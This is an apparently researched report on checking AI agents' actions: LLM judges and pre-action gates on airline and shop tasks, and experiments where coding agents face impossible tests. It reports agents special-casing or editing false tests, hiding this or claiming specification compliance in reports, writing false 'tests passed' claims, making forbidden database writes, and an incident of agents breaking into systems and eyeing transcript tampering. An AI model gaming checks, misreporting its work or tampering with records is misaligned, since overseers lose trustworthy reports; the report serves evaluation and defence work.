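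The benchmark's answer key can also be wrong, so the human labels are a useful second standard. When the results are weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, the benchmark's scoring agreed with the human labels on whether a conversation was handled correctly 82% of the time. The simple rule agreed 77% of the time, the judge with the policy 62%, and the judge without the policy 58%. Calling every conversation correct would have scored 57%. The judge without the policy wrongly passed 40% of all conversations and wrongly rejected 2%.

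When judging whether the agent kept to the policy, none of the four evaluators beat the rule "always say yes", which scored 69%. The two people agreed on this question for only 65% of the conversations at first, and for 74% after they met and decided to judge only the state at the end of the conversation. Part of the difficulty may therefore lie in the question itself.

### Eleven forbidden writes

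A write is a tool call that changes the database. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a write in a task that called for none, and the labellers confirmed that this was wrong. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. It had received shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test with the full transcripts and added two larger models.

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
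|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger reasoning model than the other two, and it was clearly the best judge without the policy, but it still approved 6 of the 11 forbidden writes. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

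Once it had the policy, the judge caught every forbidden write, but it also failed 73% of the conversations in which the agent had done everything right. Its agreement with the labels on correct handling fell from 74% to 58%. In theory, extra information can't worsen the best possible trade-off between the two kinds of error, but this judge used the policy poorly.

Some of those 40 failures may reflect a stricter standard rather than a mistake. The labellers excused missteps that the agent corrected by the end, while a judge given the policy might count every one. An operator has to decide which standard a gate should apply before choosing a judge for it.

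A larger judge may also lack information that greater skill can't replace. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to score agents' planned tool calls and compared the scores with a program's. As requests became harder, agreement fell 1.5 times faster without a reference answer than with one. On the hardest requests without a reference answer, agreement was between 77% and 82% for all six judges, whatever their size. The researchers made requests harder by wording them more ambiguously while keeping the same answer key, so some requests may not have contained enough information to determine the right plan.

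### A rule that was told the answer

The simple rule caught all 11 forbidden writes without calling a model, but it couldn't have missed any. It fails every conversation that contains a write when the answer key includes none, and only such writes were counted among the 11.

A fairer comparison of the evaluators uses all 53 conversations in which the labellers thought the agent's decision about writing was wrong. The rule caught 24 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark's scoring caught 40. In 25 of the 29 cases that the rule missed, a write was due but the agent made the wrong one or acted at the wrong time. An agent that cancelled the wrong booking would pass the rule as long as the customer was entitled to cancel some booking. The rule's advantage is that it gave very few false rejections.

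The rule also requires knowing in advance whether each task calls for a write, and a company with live customers usually doesn't know this. Im suggests that the company could specify it for each type of request. This works for questions about baggage allowances, which never call for a write, but not for cancellations, because booking 4WQ150 qualifies for cancellation and a week-old, uninsured economy booking doesn't. To supply this information, the airline would have to apply its cancellation policy to the booking, which is the job it wanted the gate to do.

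### Gates that read a shortened record

Im also asked whether gates reduce forbidden writes. Without gates, agents made forbidden writes in 58 of 300 airline conversations (19.3%) but only 2 of 240 shop conversations (0.8%), so gates had little to prevent in the shop.

Before each write, a verifier (GPT-4.1-mini again) read the policy and a digest of the conversation. Only the strictest of the three designs could block a write. That design returned a rejected write to the agent for up to two revisions. If the verifier still rejected the write, the system blocked it and transferred the customer to a human.

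This design had no statistically significant effect. In matched airline runs with the smaller agent, 11 forbidden writes occurred only without gates and 4 only with them. With GPT-4.1, the counts were 9 and 9. In the shop, the gates turned 17 of GPT-4.1's successes into failures and 4 failures into successes, as judged by the simple rule. That difference could also be due to chance, given the study's eight comparisons.

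Records of individual conversations suggest that the gates did badly in the shop because the digest left out information the verifier needed. The digest covered the last 20 messages and kept the first 800 characters of each. In one conversation, a customer wanted to change an order, which the shop allows while the order is pending. The order's status appeared at character 950 of the tool's result, so the verifier never received it. The verifier rejected the legitimate change five times, and the gate ended the conversation. In another, long results pushed the digest over its 6,000-character limit, so the software cut it to the last 8 messages. This removed the step where the customer had proved their identity.

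Ferrando's result applies here because a pending order and a shipped one could produce the same digest. A better model or a clearer prompt therefore wouldn't have helped.

Im didn't repair the digest and rerun the experiment, so we can't tell how much of the result the digest explains. It seems to explain the false rejections better than the forbidden writes that got through, because the 800-character limit affected 59% of the shop's tool results but only 28% of the airline's, and nearly all the forbidden writes were at the airline. The verifier may simply have approved those writes, since the same model passed all 11 forbidden writes when it acted as a judge with the policy.

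### Gates on the same tasks that did help

Three other experiments on the τ²-Bench airline tasks found a benefit from gates.

| Gates | How they reach a verdict | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Im | A small model reads the policy and a digest | No significant change in forbidden writes |
| Reddy and colleagues | Hand-written code reads the database | Success per run: +12 points |
| *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* | 16 rules, which a model wrote from the policy | Success per run: +15 points; runs with a wrongful write: −19 points |
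| *PolicyGuard* | A model reads the policy, a checklist and the whole conversation | Success in all four runs: +12, +6 and +12 points |

The experiments differ too much in their agents and measures for us to rank these gates. Reddy and colleagues' figure is for gpt-4o-mini, which is weaker than either of Im's agents and so made more errors for the gates to prevent. They also measured whether the final database was correct, while Im counted forbidden writes, which can fall without more tasks succeeding.

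*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) measured both. It defines a wrongful write more broadly than Im does, counting any write that doesn't match the answer key, such as a refund of the wrong amount. Both improvements were larger than chance would easily explain. The gate refused only 33 calls, 14 of them for cancellations that the policy didn't allow.

The *PolicyGuard* result (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) matters most here because that gate also relies on a model's judgment. The system, which is different from the privacy filter of the same name, uses a verifier that is as capable as the agent and reads the whole conversation. The share of airline tasks that succeeded in all four runs rose from 46% to 58% with GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Not all of these gains are statistically clear on their own, but together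 they are evidence that the gate helps.

Kang and colleagues also tested the effect of missing evidence directly, by removing the dialogue between customer and agent from the verifier's input and leaving the policy and the tool records. In 104 runs of tasks that required a change to the database, the verifier let no change through. With the dialogue restored, 26% of those runs succeeded. The airline requires the customer's explicit confirmation, which appears only in the dialogue, so without it the verifier had no grounds to approve a change. On tasks where the agent should refuse, the verifier scored 99% without the dialogue, but any verifier that blocked everything would do the same.

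The checklist also seems to matter. A model had written it in advance from the policy, with separate requirements for each tool. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four runs on 5 without any gate, on 2 when the verifier had only the policy text, and on 5 when the verifier also had the checklist. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the result for GPT-5.6 Sol when it received a policy document and no guidance on how to apply it.

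### Judging what an action will lead to

All these judges assess an action by what has already happened. Some newer gates use a model to predict an action's consequences and block the action if the prediction looks dangerous. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested such predictions on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks. In one version, the agent could request a prediction and was free to ignore it. In the other, a gate checked proposed actions and returned the risky ones for revision. The table compares results with that gate to results without predictions.

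| Model | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

On digital tasks the gate improved safety for all four models, though two of them completed noticeably less work. On household tasks only Gemini clearly gained. Optional predictions had little effect, and on digital tasks they lowered the safety score for two of the four models. The gate also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on digital tasks and about 3.2 times as many on household tasks.

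The results were uneven partly because the predictions weren't very good. Several models missed many more risky actions when they had to look beyond the next step. Their overall accuracy often hid this, because most actions are harmless and a model that predicts "no risk" is usually right.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the content of the predictions mattered by replacing the explanations with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The researchers conclude that safety gains can persist without meaningful predictions.

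That conclusion needs a qualification, because four of the five kinds of corruption, including this one, left intact the model's judgment of whether the action was risky, which drives the gate. The gate kept blocking the same kinds of action, but the agent no longer received the reason. So the experiment shows that the explanations weren't needed for the safety gain, at least with Qwen, and that they probably helped the agent finish its work. With Gemini, irrelevant text lowered both scores.

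The fifth corruption reversed the risk judgment. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, its highest in the experiment, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Most actions are harmless, so a reversed gate blocks most of them, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. Anyone choosing a gate by safety score alone would therefore have chosen the reversed one.

A case from the household tasks shows another weakness. An agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked this and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the model put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the gate let it pour even though the strip was still live.

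### Acting only on confident answers

A gate with a risk threshold is only as reliable as the risk estimates it receives. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate that uses a "decision model", which answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of text. In advance, another model turns the policy into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed the cancellation, and writes code for facts in the records, such as the hours since booking. The gate treats an answer as no only if the decision model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If the model gives a 20% probability that the customer confirmed, the gate still counts the answer as yes.

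This choice accepts many false passes to avoid false rejections. On 260 labelled airline writes, the decision model's answers caught 32 of the 101 bad ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 159 good ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy, caught more of the bad writes but wrongly flagged more of the good ones. Even perfect answers to the questions would have caught at most 59 of the bad writes, because the other 42 broke no rule that the questions covered. Those rules came from the policy, and a write can follow the policy without doing what the customer asked.

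The 5% threshold doesn't carry over from one model to another. On the shorter conversations, a smaller decision model caught 8 of 69 bad writes at 5% and 16 at 10%, with no false alarms at either setting. The researchers chose the 10% threshold using the labels, so that result somewhat overstates the smaller model's performance. Still, an operator who replaced the model and kept the old threshold would change how the gate behaves.

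The effect on completed tasks varied. For GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, with one run per task, the results were:

| Gate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Code and model questions | 72% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Model questions only | 57% |
| Every write sent back once, without checking it | 50% |

Most of the gain seems to come from code. The model's questions may add something, but the difference between 68% and 72% is two tasks. The last row suggests that GPT-4.1's gain didn't come merely from getting a second chance. A second chance was enough for another agent, gpt-oss-120b, which gained as much from having every write sent back as from the full gate.

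The largest gains were on τ²-Bench's telephone-company tasks, where all eight agents improved. There the gate also checked whether an agent was giving up before it had tried every required repair, which is separate from checking whether an action is allowed. These gains disappeared when a different model played the customer.

Like Sah and colleagues' verifier, this gate eventually stops blocking the agent. After it has sent a write back twice, it lets the agent's next proposal through without a check.

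### Plain-English rules in a commercial product

Google Cloud already sells a gate of this kind. Its documentation for "semantic governance policies" describes a service that checks each tool call an agent's model proposes. An administrator writes the rules in plain English, and a second language model applies them without translating them into code. This second model receives the user's request, the rules, the list of tools, the conversation history and the proposed calls. It returns "allow" or "deny", with a reason for each denial. The service removes denied calls from the response before the agent receives it.

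The service checks whether an action matches what the user wanted and whether it obeys the company's rules, and a call must pass both checks. Under the first, an agent asked to summarise a calendar shouldn't start sending email. An administrator can turn this check off. In one example of the second, a rule forbids automatic refunds above $75, and the service rejects a refund of $89.

Google Cloud presents the service as an addition to access controls and other fixed safeguards, and gives no error rates for it. A buyer would have to measure these on its own agents, using both forbidden and allowed actions. The service's listed inputs include the conversation history but no separate access to the company's records, so checking a rule that shipping addresses must already be validated seems to depend on whether the history contains evidence of the validation.

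The refund limit doesn't need a language model, because a line of code can compare the amount with $75 and will correctly identify $75.01 as over the limit every time. The intent check is a better use of a model, since no database field records whether sending an email is part of summarising a calendar.

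## Experiments with impossible coding tasks

When a coding agent's change passes every test, someone usually has to read the code to find out whether the agent did the work or gamed the tests, and reviewers may disagree. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by taking tasks from existing benchmarks and changing a test so that it contradicts the written specification. No solution that follows the specification can then pass, so any pass shows that the agent followed the test instead, or changed it.

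### One function with one false test

Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small tasks of this kind for *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, including one about leap years. Its specification gives the usual calendar rule, under which 1900 is not a leap year. Four tests are consistent with the rule, but the fifth passes only if the code treats 1900 as a leap year. The agent has roughly four options.

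| What the agent does | All tests pass? | Code follows the specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule and reports the false test | No | Yes |
| Adds an exception for 1900 | Yes | No |
| Drops the rule about centuries | Yes, unless another test covers it | No |
| Changes the fifth test | Yes | Yes |

A gate that requires all tests to pass rejects the first agent, which did what the specification asked, and accepts the other three. The fourth agent's code is correct, but it changed the condition the gate checks, usually against an explicit instruction. Zhong and colleagues count what the last three agents did as cheating. Some later researchers are more lenient about the third, because a general rule that happens to fit the tests could be an honest mistake.

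Zhong and colleagues call this kind of change "one-off". Their "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a second one that requires a different answer for the same input. For example, one test might pass only if the code treats 1900 as a leap year, and the other only if it doesn't. A simple exception for 1900 can't satisfy both, so these tasks are harder to game without editing a test.

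The method depends on the altered test being wrong. A language model made the changes, and for tasks from SWE-bench the researchers checked that both the original solution and an unchanged program failed the altered test. They discarded the one-off changes that didn't meet this standard, about 9% of them. When they hid the tests from the agents, passes fell almost to zero, which suggests that honest solutions rarely pass by luck.

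### What the first models did

In the 2025 results, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained algorithm problems, it passed only 2.9%. Companies have since replaced all of the models, so the comparisons between conditions are now more useful than the rates themselves. The table gives GPT-5's pass rates on conflicting tasks.

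| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| A way to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

On LiveCodeBench, the loosest instructions told the agent to follow the specification and pass all tests. The strictest instructions told it to look for flawed tests, and to stop and explain any it found rather than write code to fit them. The strictest instructions nearly eliminated gaming of the tests on small problems but reduced it much less in large projects. The option to stop worked well for OpenAI's models and much less well for Claude Opus 4.1.

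Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing the tests but not from writing code to fit them. This helped most with the Claude models of the time, which mainly gamed tasks by editing tests.

### Truthgate

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran newer models on the LiveCodeBench tasks.

| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
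| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

In every case the agent had fitted its code to the false test. Sonnet did this far more often than the larger Opus or the smaller Haiku, so a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how often it will game tests.

Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and ran it again on 60 of the one-off tasks.

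| Added sentence | Impossible tasks passed, of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will check the full record for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work and the test results | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

Each reduction was larger than chance would easily explain. Sonnet solved 28 or 29 of 30 unaltered tasks under every condition, so the sentences did not greatly reduce its success on ordinary work. When Ghosh later repeated the comparison for "This session is recorded", the counts were 24 without the sentence and 6 with it.

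Sonnet may have gamed less because it expected to be caught, or because the sentence reminded it of a standard it already had. The strongest sentence doesn't mention an observer, which favours the second explanation. Ghosh also ran a version in which the instructions falsely described one tool as unrecorded. If the expectation of being caught had been the main restraint, gaming should have moved to that tool. Sonnet gamed 4 of 60 tasks in this version and never used that tool to do so, but with so few cases, a small shift toward it is still possible.

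The sentence has to be there from the start because half of the gamed solutions appeared by the agent's fourth turn. In 16 of 55 cases, the agent read the tests, saw the false one and wrote a special case to fit it before running any tests.

### Disclosure, asked and unasked

Ghosh collected 55 gamed runs, some with the notice about an AI reviewer and some without. After each one, the same model had to write a final report saying what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. The models disclosed the special case in all 55 reports. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 gamed runs. They had mostly written nothing to the user, rather than giving a false account. But an operator who received only the finished code and a passing test report would not have learned of the problem.

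A gate could therefore require a report before it accepts a change. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar requirement earlier: the agent must state a reason for every command or file edit before it runs. Two open-weight models gamed 49 of 400 impossible tasks, and their stated reasons disclosed the gaming in 44 of these. The system also compared what the agent said a command would do with what the command actually did. This revealed contradictions in only 3 runs, and the stated reasons had already disclosed the gaming in all 3, so detection depended almost entirely on the agents' candour.

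Other models were less candid in Ozer and Nti's study. Every agent could submit a report, but only 30% of the reports on gamed tasks clearly explained the conflict. A gate that relied on these reports would have missed most of the gaming.

### A judge and a set of rules on the same runs

Ghosh compared two ways of detecting the gaming automatically. A judge (Sonnet 5.5 again) caught all 55 gamed runs and flagged 5 of 202 honest ones. Fixed rules caught 27 of the 55 and also flagged 5 honest runs. The rules checked for events such as a changed test file or an attempt to use the network, and for test values that appeared in the solution, but they couldn't determine what a piece of code was for.

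Im's judge did much worse on airline conversations, where it passed all 11 forbidden writes. In Ghosh's tasks, the evidence was a short function with a conspicuous exception, and the judge's instructions specified what to look for. The judge did just as well when it saw only the final reports, which is unsurprising because all 55 disclosed the special case. Gaming is harder to detect in larger projects. Zhong and colleagues' judges caught 86–89% of gamed LiveCodeBench runs but only 42–65% of gamed SWE-bench runs. Those were 2025 models, and newer judges may do better.

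### Why the record is outside the agent's reach

Any such comparison needs a reliable account of what the agent did. A coding agent often works on the same machine that stores its code, its test results and the log of its session. If the agent can change the files a gate reads, the gate's verdict depends partly on the agent.

Ghosh's system therefore runs the agent in an isolated environment and keeps the evidence on a machine outside it. That machine records every tool call as it happens and digitally signs the record, so any later change makes verification fail. It also counts attempts to use the network. When the agent finishes, the system shuts down the environment, copies the files and runs the tests on the copy. The system computes each verdict from this evidence, and anyone with the record can recompute it.

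In a demonstration with eight scripted agents, a simple stand-in for a judge read a log that the agents could edit. It judged seven correctly but misjudged the one that had rewritten its log. When it read a copy kept elsewhere, it judged all eight correctly. Ghosh then gave Sonnet the chance to edit its log in 40 runs, and it never did, which is compatible with a true tampering rate of up to about 9%. Ozer and Nti, however, cite an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least 20% of those agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts.

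A protected record also preserves the order of events. In 5 of the 40 runs, before running the tests, Sonnet wrote a report claiming that they had passed. The tests then failed and Sonnet corrected the report each time, so the final files don't show the false claim. In one run, the agent tried to use the network, and only the network counter recorded the attempt. The judge missed this but caught the one gamed solution among the 40 runs, which the automatic checks on the signed record missed. Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the protected record, since neither replaces the other.

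Users still have to trust whoever runs the outer machine and holds the signing keys. The record protects only the facts and the computation. The fifth leap-year test would still be wrong on a perfectly secure machine, and so would a gate that required it to pass.

### Pressure, auditors and what the agents reported

Ozer and Nti used the 20 small tasks to test whether criminological theories of human rule-breaking predict what agents do. They instructed each agent to write the function as specified and leave the test file alone, and told it that the task would be accepted once every test passed. Some runs added pressure, either a history of failure and criticism or a threat to shut the model down. Half of the runs also included a notice that a human auditor would review every file change.

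Seven models attempted each task under all six combinations of pressure and notice, for 120 runs per model. The researchers preregistered the plan for five models and added Gemini and Kimi afterwards.

| Model | Gamed runs, of 120 | Gamed runs in which the report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
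| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The differences between models were far larger than the effects of pressure. Among the three registered models that gamed tasks, a history of failure raised the gaming rate from 68% to 86%, but the rate was 67% with the shutdown threat. The planned test combined both kinds of pressure, and neither its result nor the overall effect of the auditor notice in the registered models was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But the notice clearly lowered the rate for two of the seven models, from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3.

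GPT-5.6 Sol's answers about what it would do did not reliably predict what it did. In an earlier part of the study, it rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas about tasks at work, some of which involved tests, but it then gamed 86% of the coding tasks.

Sonnet 5.5 never gamed a task in Ozer and Nti's experiment, although it passed 39 of Ghosh's 90 one-off tasks. Ozer and Nti used much simpler functions, so the false test is obvious. Their agents could also finish by submitting a report, while Ghosh requested one only after the run had ended. GPT-5 gamed far less when it had an approved way to stop, so the option to submit a report may have had a similar effect on Sonnet. No study has tested this directly, but a model's gaming rate on one set of impossible tasks is evidently a poor predictor of its rate on another.

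### Were the agents just following the tests?

An agent that knows its work is accepted when all tests pass might reasonably treat the tests as the authority. Programmers sometimes do the same, because documentation goes out of date and a test may be the most recent statement of what a team wants. On this view, an agent whose code treats 1900 as a leap year has chosen between two conflicting instructions, and whoever wrote them is to blame.

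Ozer and Nti added an instruction that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. No model gamed any of the 280 runs, and in 279 the agent left the false test failing and reported the conflict. Without the instruction, the five models that gamed tasks did so in 88% of comparable runs. These models were all able to act honestly, so most of the gaming must have depended on an ambiguity that the operator could have removed.

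Besides setting a priority, the added instruction told agents to leave the test failing and explain why, and assured them that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. Any of these might have been enough on its own. Ozer and Nti added this condition after the main experiment and didn't test the parts separately.

The agents' reports are harder to reconcile with the objection, because an agent that sincerely regarded the tests as the authority would have no reason to conceal its choice. In 454 of the 467 gamed runs, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, and in 161 it described its own approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Yet the agent clearly explained the conflict in only 142 reports, and in 101 it stated or implied that the code followed the specification. Two language models made these classifications, which no person checked, and each count includes only the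 runs on which both models agreed.

The objection fits some models better than others. Kimi K3 usually explained what it had done and asked the team to correct the test, as a conscientious programmer who had decided to follow the tests might. Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained the conflict in 120 runs. In one task it wrote an exception for the exact input in the false test and kept the correct method for every other input. That is hard to interpret as a sincere belief about what the function should do, because someone who believed that the calendar had changed would presumably treat 1800 as a leap year too.

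Some agents also game tests when the instructions are much clearer. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents an explicit rule against special-casing test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. GPT-5.6 Luna gamed 30 of 68 tasks when it was also told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and 4 of 68 when it wasn't. The agents given this statement worked alone while the others worked in teams, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. But in another of Vaid's experiments, agents working alone without the statement gamed only 7% of tasks, so the statement probably explains most of the difference, even though the rule against special-casing still applied.

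How a gate scores partial success also matters. *Why do models task game* (2026) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek v4 Pro had to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly expected 7 not to be prime. In one version, the agent got credit for each test it passed. In the other, it got credit only if it passed all six, which is how merge gates normally work. The agent wrote code to fit the false test more often under the all-or-nothing rule, whether or not the instructions forbade this. It typically regarded the test as a bug. If it had simply been deferring to the tests, the scoring should have made little difference, although an all-or-nothing rule might also suggest that the user cares more about every test.

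So the objection explains much of why the rates are so high and makes them a poor measure of dishonesty, but it doesn't explain why so many agents didn't report what they had done.

The agent's motive may not matter much to the operator. NIST, the US standards agency, takes this view of cheating in evaluations, holding that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model understood it. Likewise, a gate that accepts a function treating 1900 as a leap year has given a false pass, even if the agent acted in good faith.

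### How one false pass leads to others

Agents that work in teams can often see which earlier submissions the gate accepted. Vaid gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted solution that gamed the tests, 94% gamed the tests too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the false test in all 84 cases.

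An accepted solution could suggest to later agents that gaming is allowed and also show them how to do it. Changing only the solution's label helps separate these effects. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the apparent permission mattered, but most agents still copied the solution. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 gamed solutions, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also gamed the task. A check that rejects a bad submission but leaves it where other agents can read it may still let gaming spread. Vaid planted the first gamed solution in most of these experiments, so they don't show how often agents would start such a chain on their own.

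A teammate's message can have a similar effect without any code. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) used a scripted teammate that told agents either that it had gamed its own false test or that it had left the test failing and reported it. DeepSeek gamed 78% of tasks when the teammate was silent, 98% when the teammate said it had gamed the test, and 45% when it said it had reported the test. The effect was much smaller across all seven models, largely because several had no room to change. The two Claude models never gamed a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, usually before the teammate had posted anything.

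### Finding the conflict before the agent starts

The operator could also look for conflicts in advance. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gamed 81% of SWE-bench tasks whose tests had been altered. In one example, a false test required an agent to remove a security measure that the task had explicitly asked it to keep. The agent removed it, then reported that all tests passed.

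The SpecGuard system checks a task before any agent attempts it. One language model reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification in Lean. Another model translates the tests into Lean. The proof checker then determines whether any program could satisfy both. If none could, the result is a proof of the conflict, which anyone can recheck without trusting the models' reasoning.

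With GPT-5.6 Sol writing the translations, SpecGuard proved a conflict in 51% of the altered tasks, wrongly reported no conflict in 8%, and gave no conclusion in 35%. A judge that read the description and the tests wrongly reported no conflict in 40%. SpecGuard raised false alarms on 6% of unaltered tasks, compared with 2% for the judge. The researchers also collected 22 naturally occurring conflicts from recent open-source projects. SpecGuard reported 9 of them, 8 with a proof.

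Such a proof covers only the translations. If the model misreads the description, Lean will correctly prove a conflict with a requirement that the description does not contain. The researchers audited 60 of the proofs by hand and judged 52 faithful to the original task.

SpecGuard also assumes that the description is right, as did Ozer and Nti's extra instruction. That works for leap years because anyone can look up the rule. But OpenAI's audit of coding benchmarks found some descriptions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour, and a company's documentation may be older than its tests. In those cases, the proof still shows that the description and the tests conflict, but someone with authority over the software has to decide which to change.

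## Experiments with hidden tests and with training on gameable checks

Most coding tasks have an honest solution, so passing their tests doesn't prove gaming as it does on an impossible task. Researchers can instead keep some tests back. The agent works until the visible tests pass, and the researchers then run its code on held-out tests for the same task, which the agent never sees. They compare the two pass rates:

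gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Suppose a program passes 95 of 100 visible tests and 70 of 100 held-out tests, a gap of 25 percentage points. Randomly dividing one pool of tests would almost never produce a gap that large, so the visible tests overstate how well the program works. But the gap doesn't show whether the agent wrote code that recognises the visible tests or overlooked something they don't cover, as an honest programmer might.

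### Thirty programs, each with two sets of tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to 30 large programming tasks. They range from a parser for a common data format, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones.

The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test may combine all three in one query. The written specification requires these combinations, so a program that fully meets it should pass both sets of tests.

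The researchers ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and an open-source tool with several other models. Scores on the visible tests were close to perfect in most settings, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. For Claude Code, the average gap between the two was roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on how the software around it chose which attempts to develop further. Weaker models had larger gaps. Companies have since replaced most of these models, and the newer ones may well have smaller gaps.

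Longer tasks tended to have larger gaps, though the trend is looser than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports an increase of 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The detailed analysis reports 27 points, and that figure is for the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, rather than for a typical run. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no held-out ones.

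One agent came close to this on a task to build a C compiler. Its program stored the expected answers to the visible tests instead of compiling anything. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler, but the software managing the run followed a rule, written by people, to keep whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it kept the one with the stored answers.

### Other reasons for a gap

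Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed when combined. One database program passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the part that grouped rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The researchers accept that this wasn't deliberate gaming, but under their measure it still counts as reward hacking, the usual name for scoring well on a check without achieving its purpose.

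Most of the gap therefore seems to come from incomplete work that the visible tests failed to expose. The larger gaps of weaker models fit this explanation, because a less able programmer would also do worse on the harder tests. A gate that relies on the visible tests gives a false pass whether the agent gamed them or left the work incomplete, but the remedies differ. Telling an agent not to game the tests won't help if it can't make the features work together.

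The researchers added tests of combinations to the visible set, which should help if agents simply lacked feedback about combinations. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so its improvement amounts to about three tests.

A gap can arise without gaming SpecBench's visible tests. In a separate project, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler under human supervision, and the developers relied instead on an existing test suite that contained only valid programs. About half of SpecBench's held-out tests for this task come from that suite, which should have helped the compiler, but it still had a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have reported an error. The table compares this compiler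 with other results on the same task.

| C compiler | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Earlier version from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Claude's separately written compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |
| A program that fails every test | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The useless program in the last row is the best of the four if judged by the gap alone. An operator choosing software should look first at the held-out pass rate, then use the gap to judge how misleading the visible tests can be.

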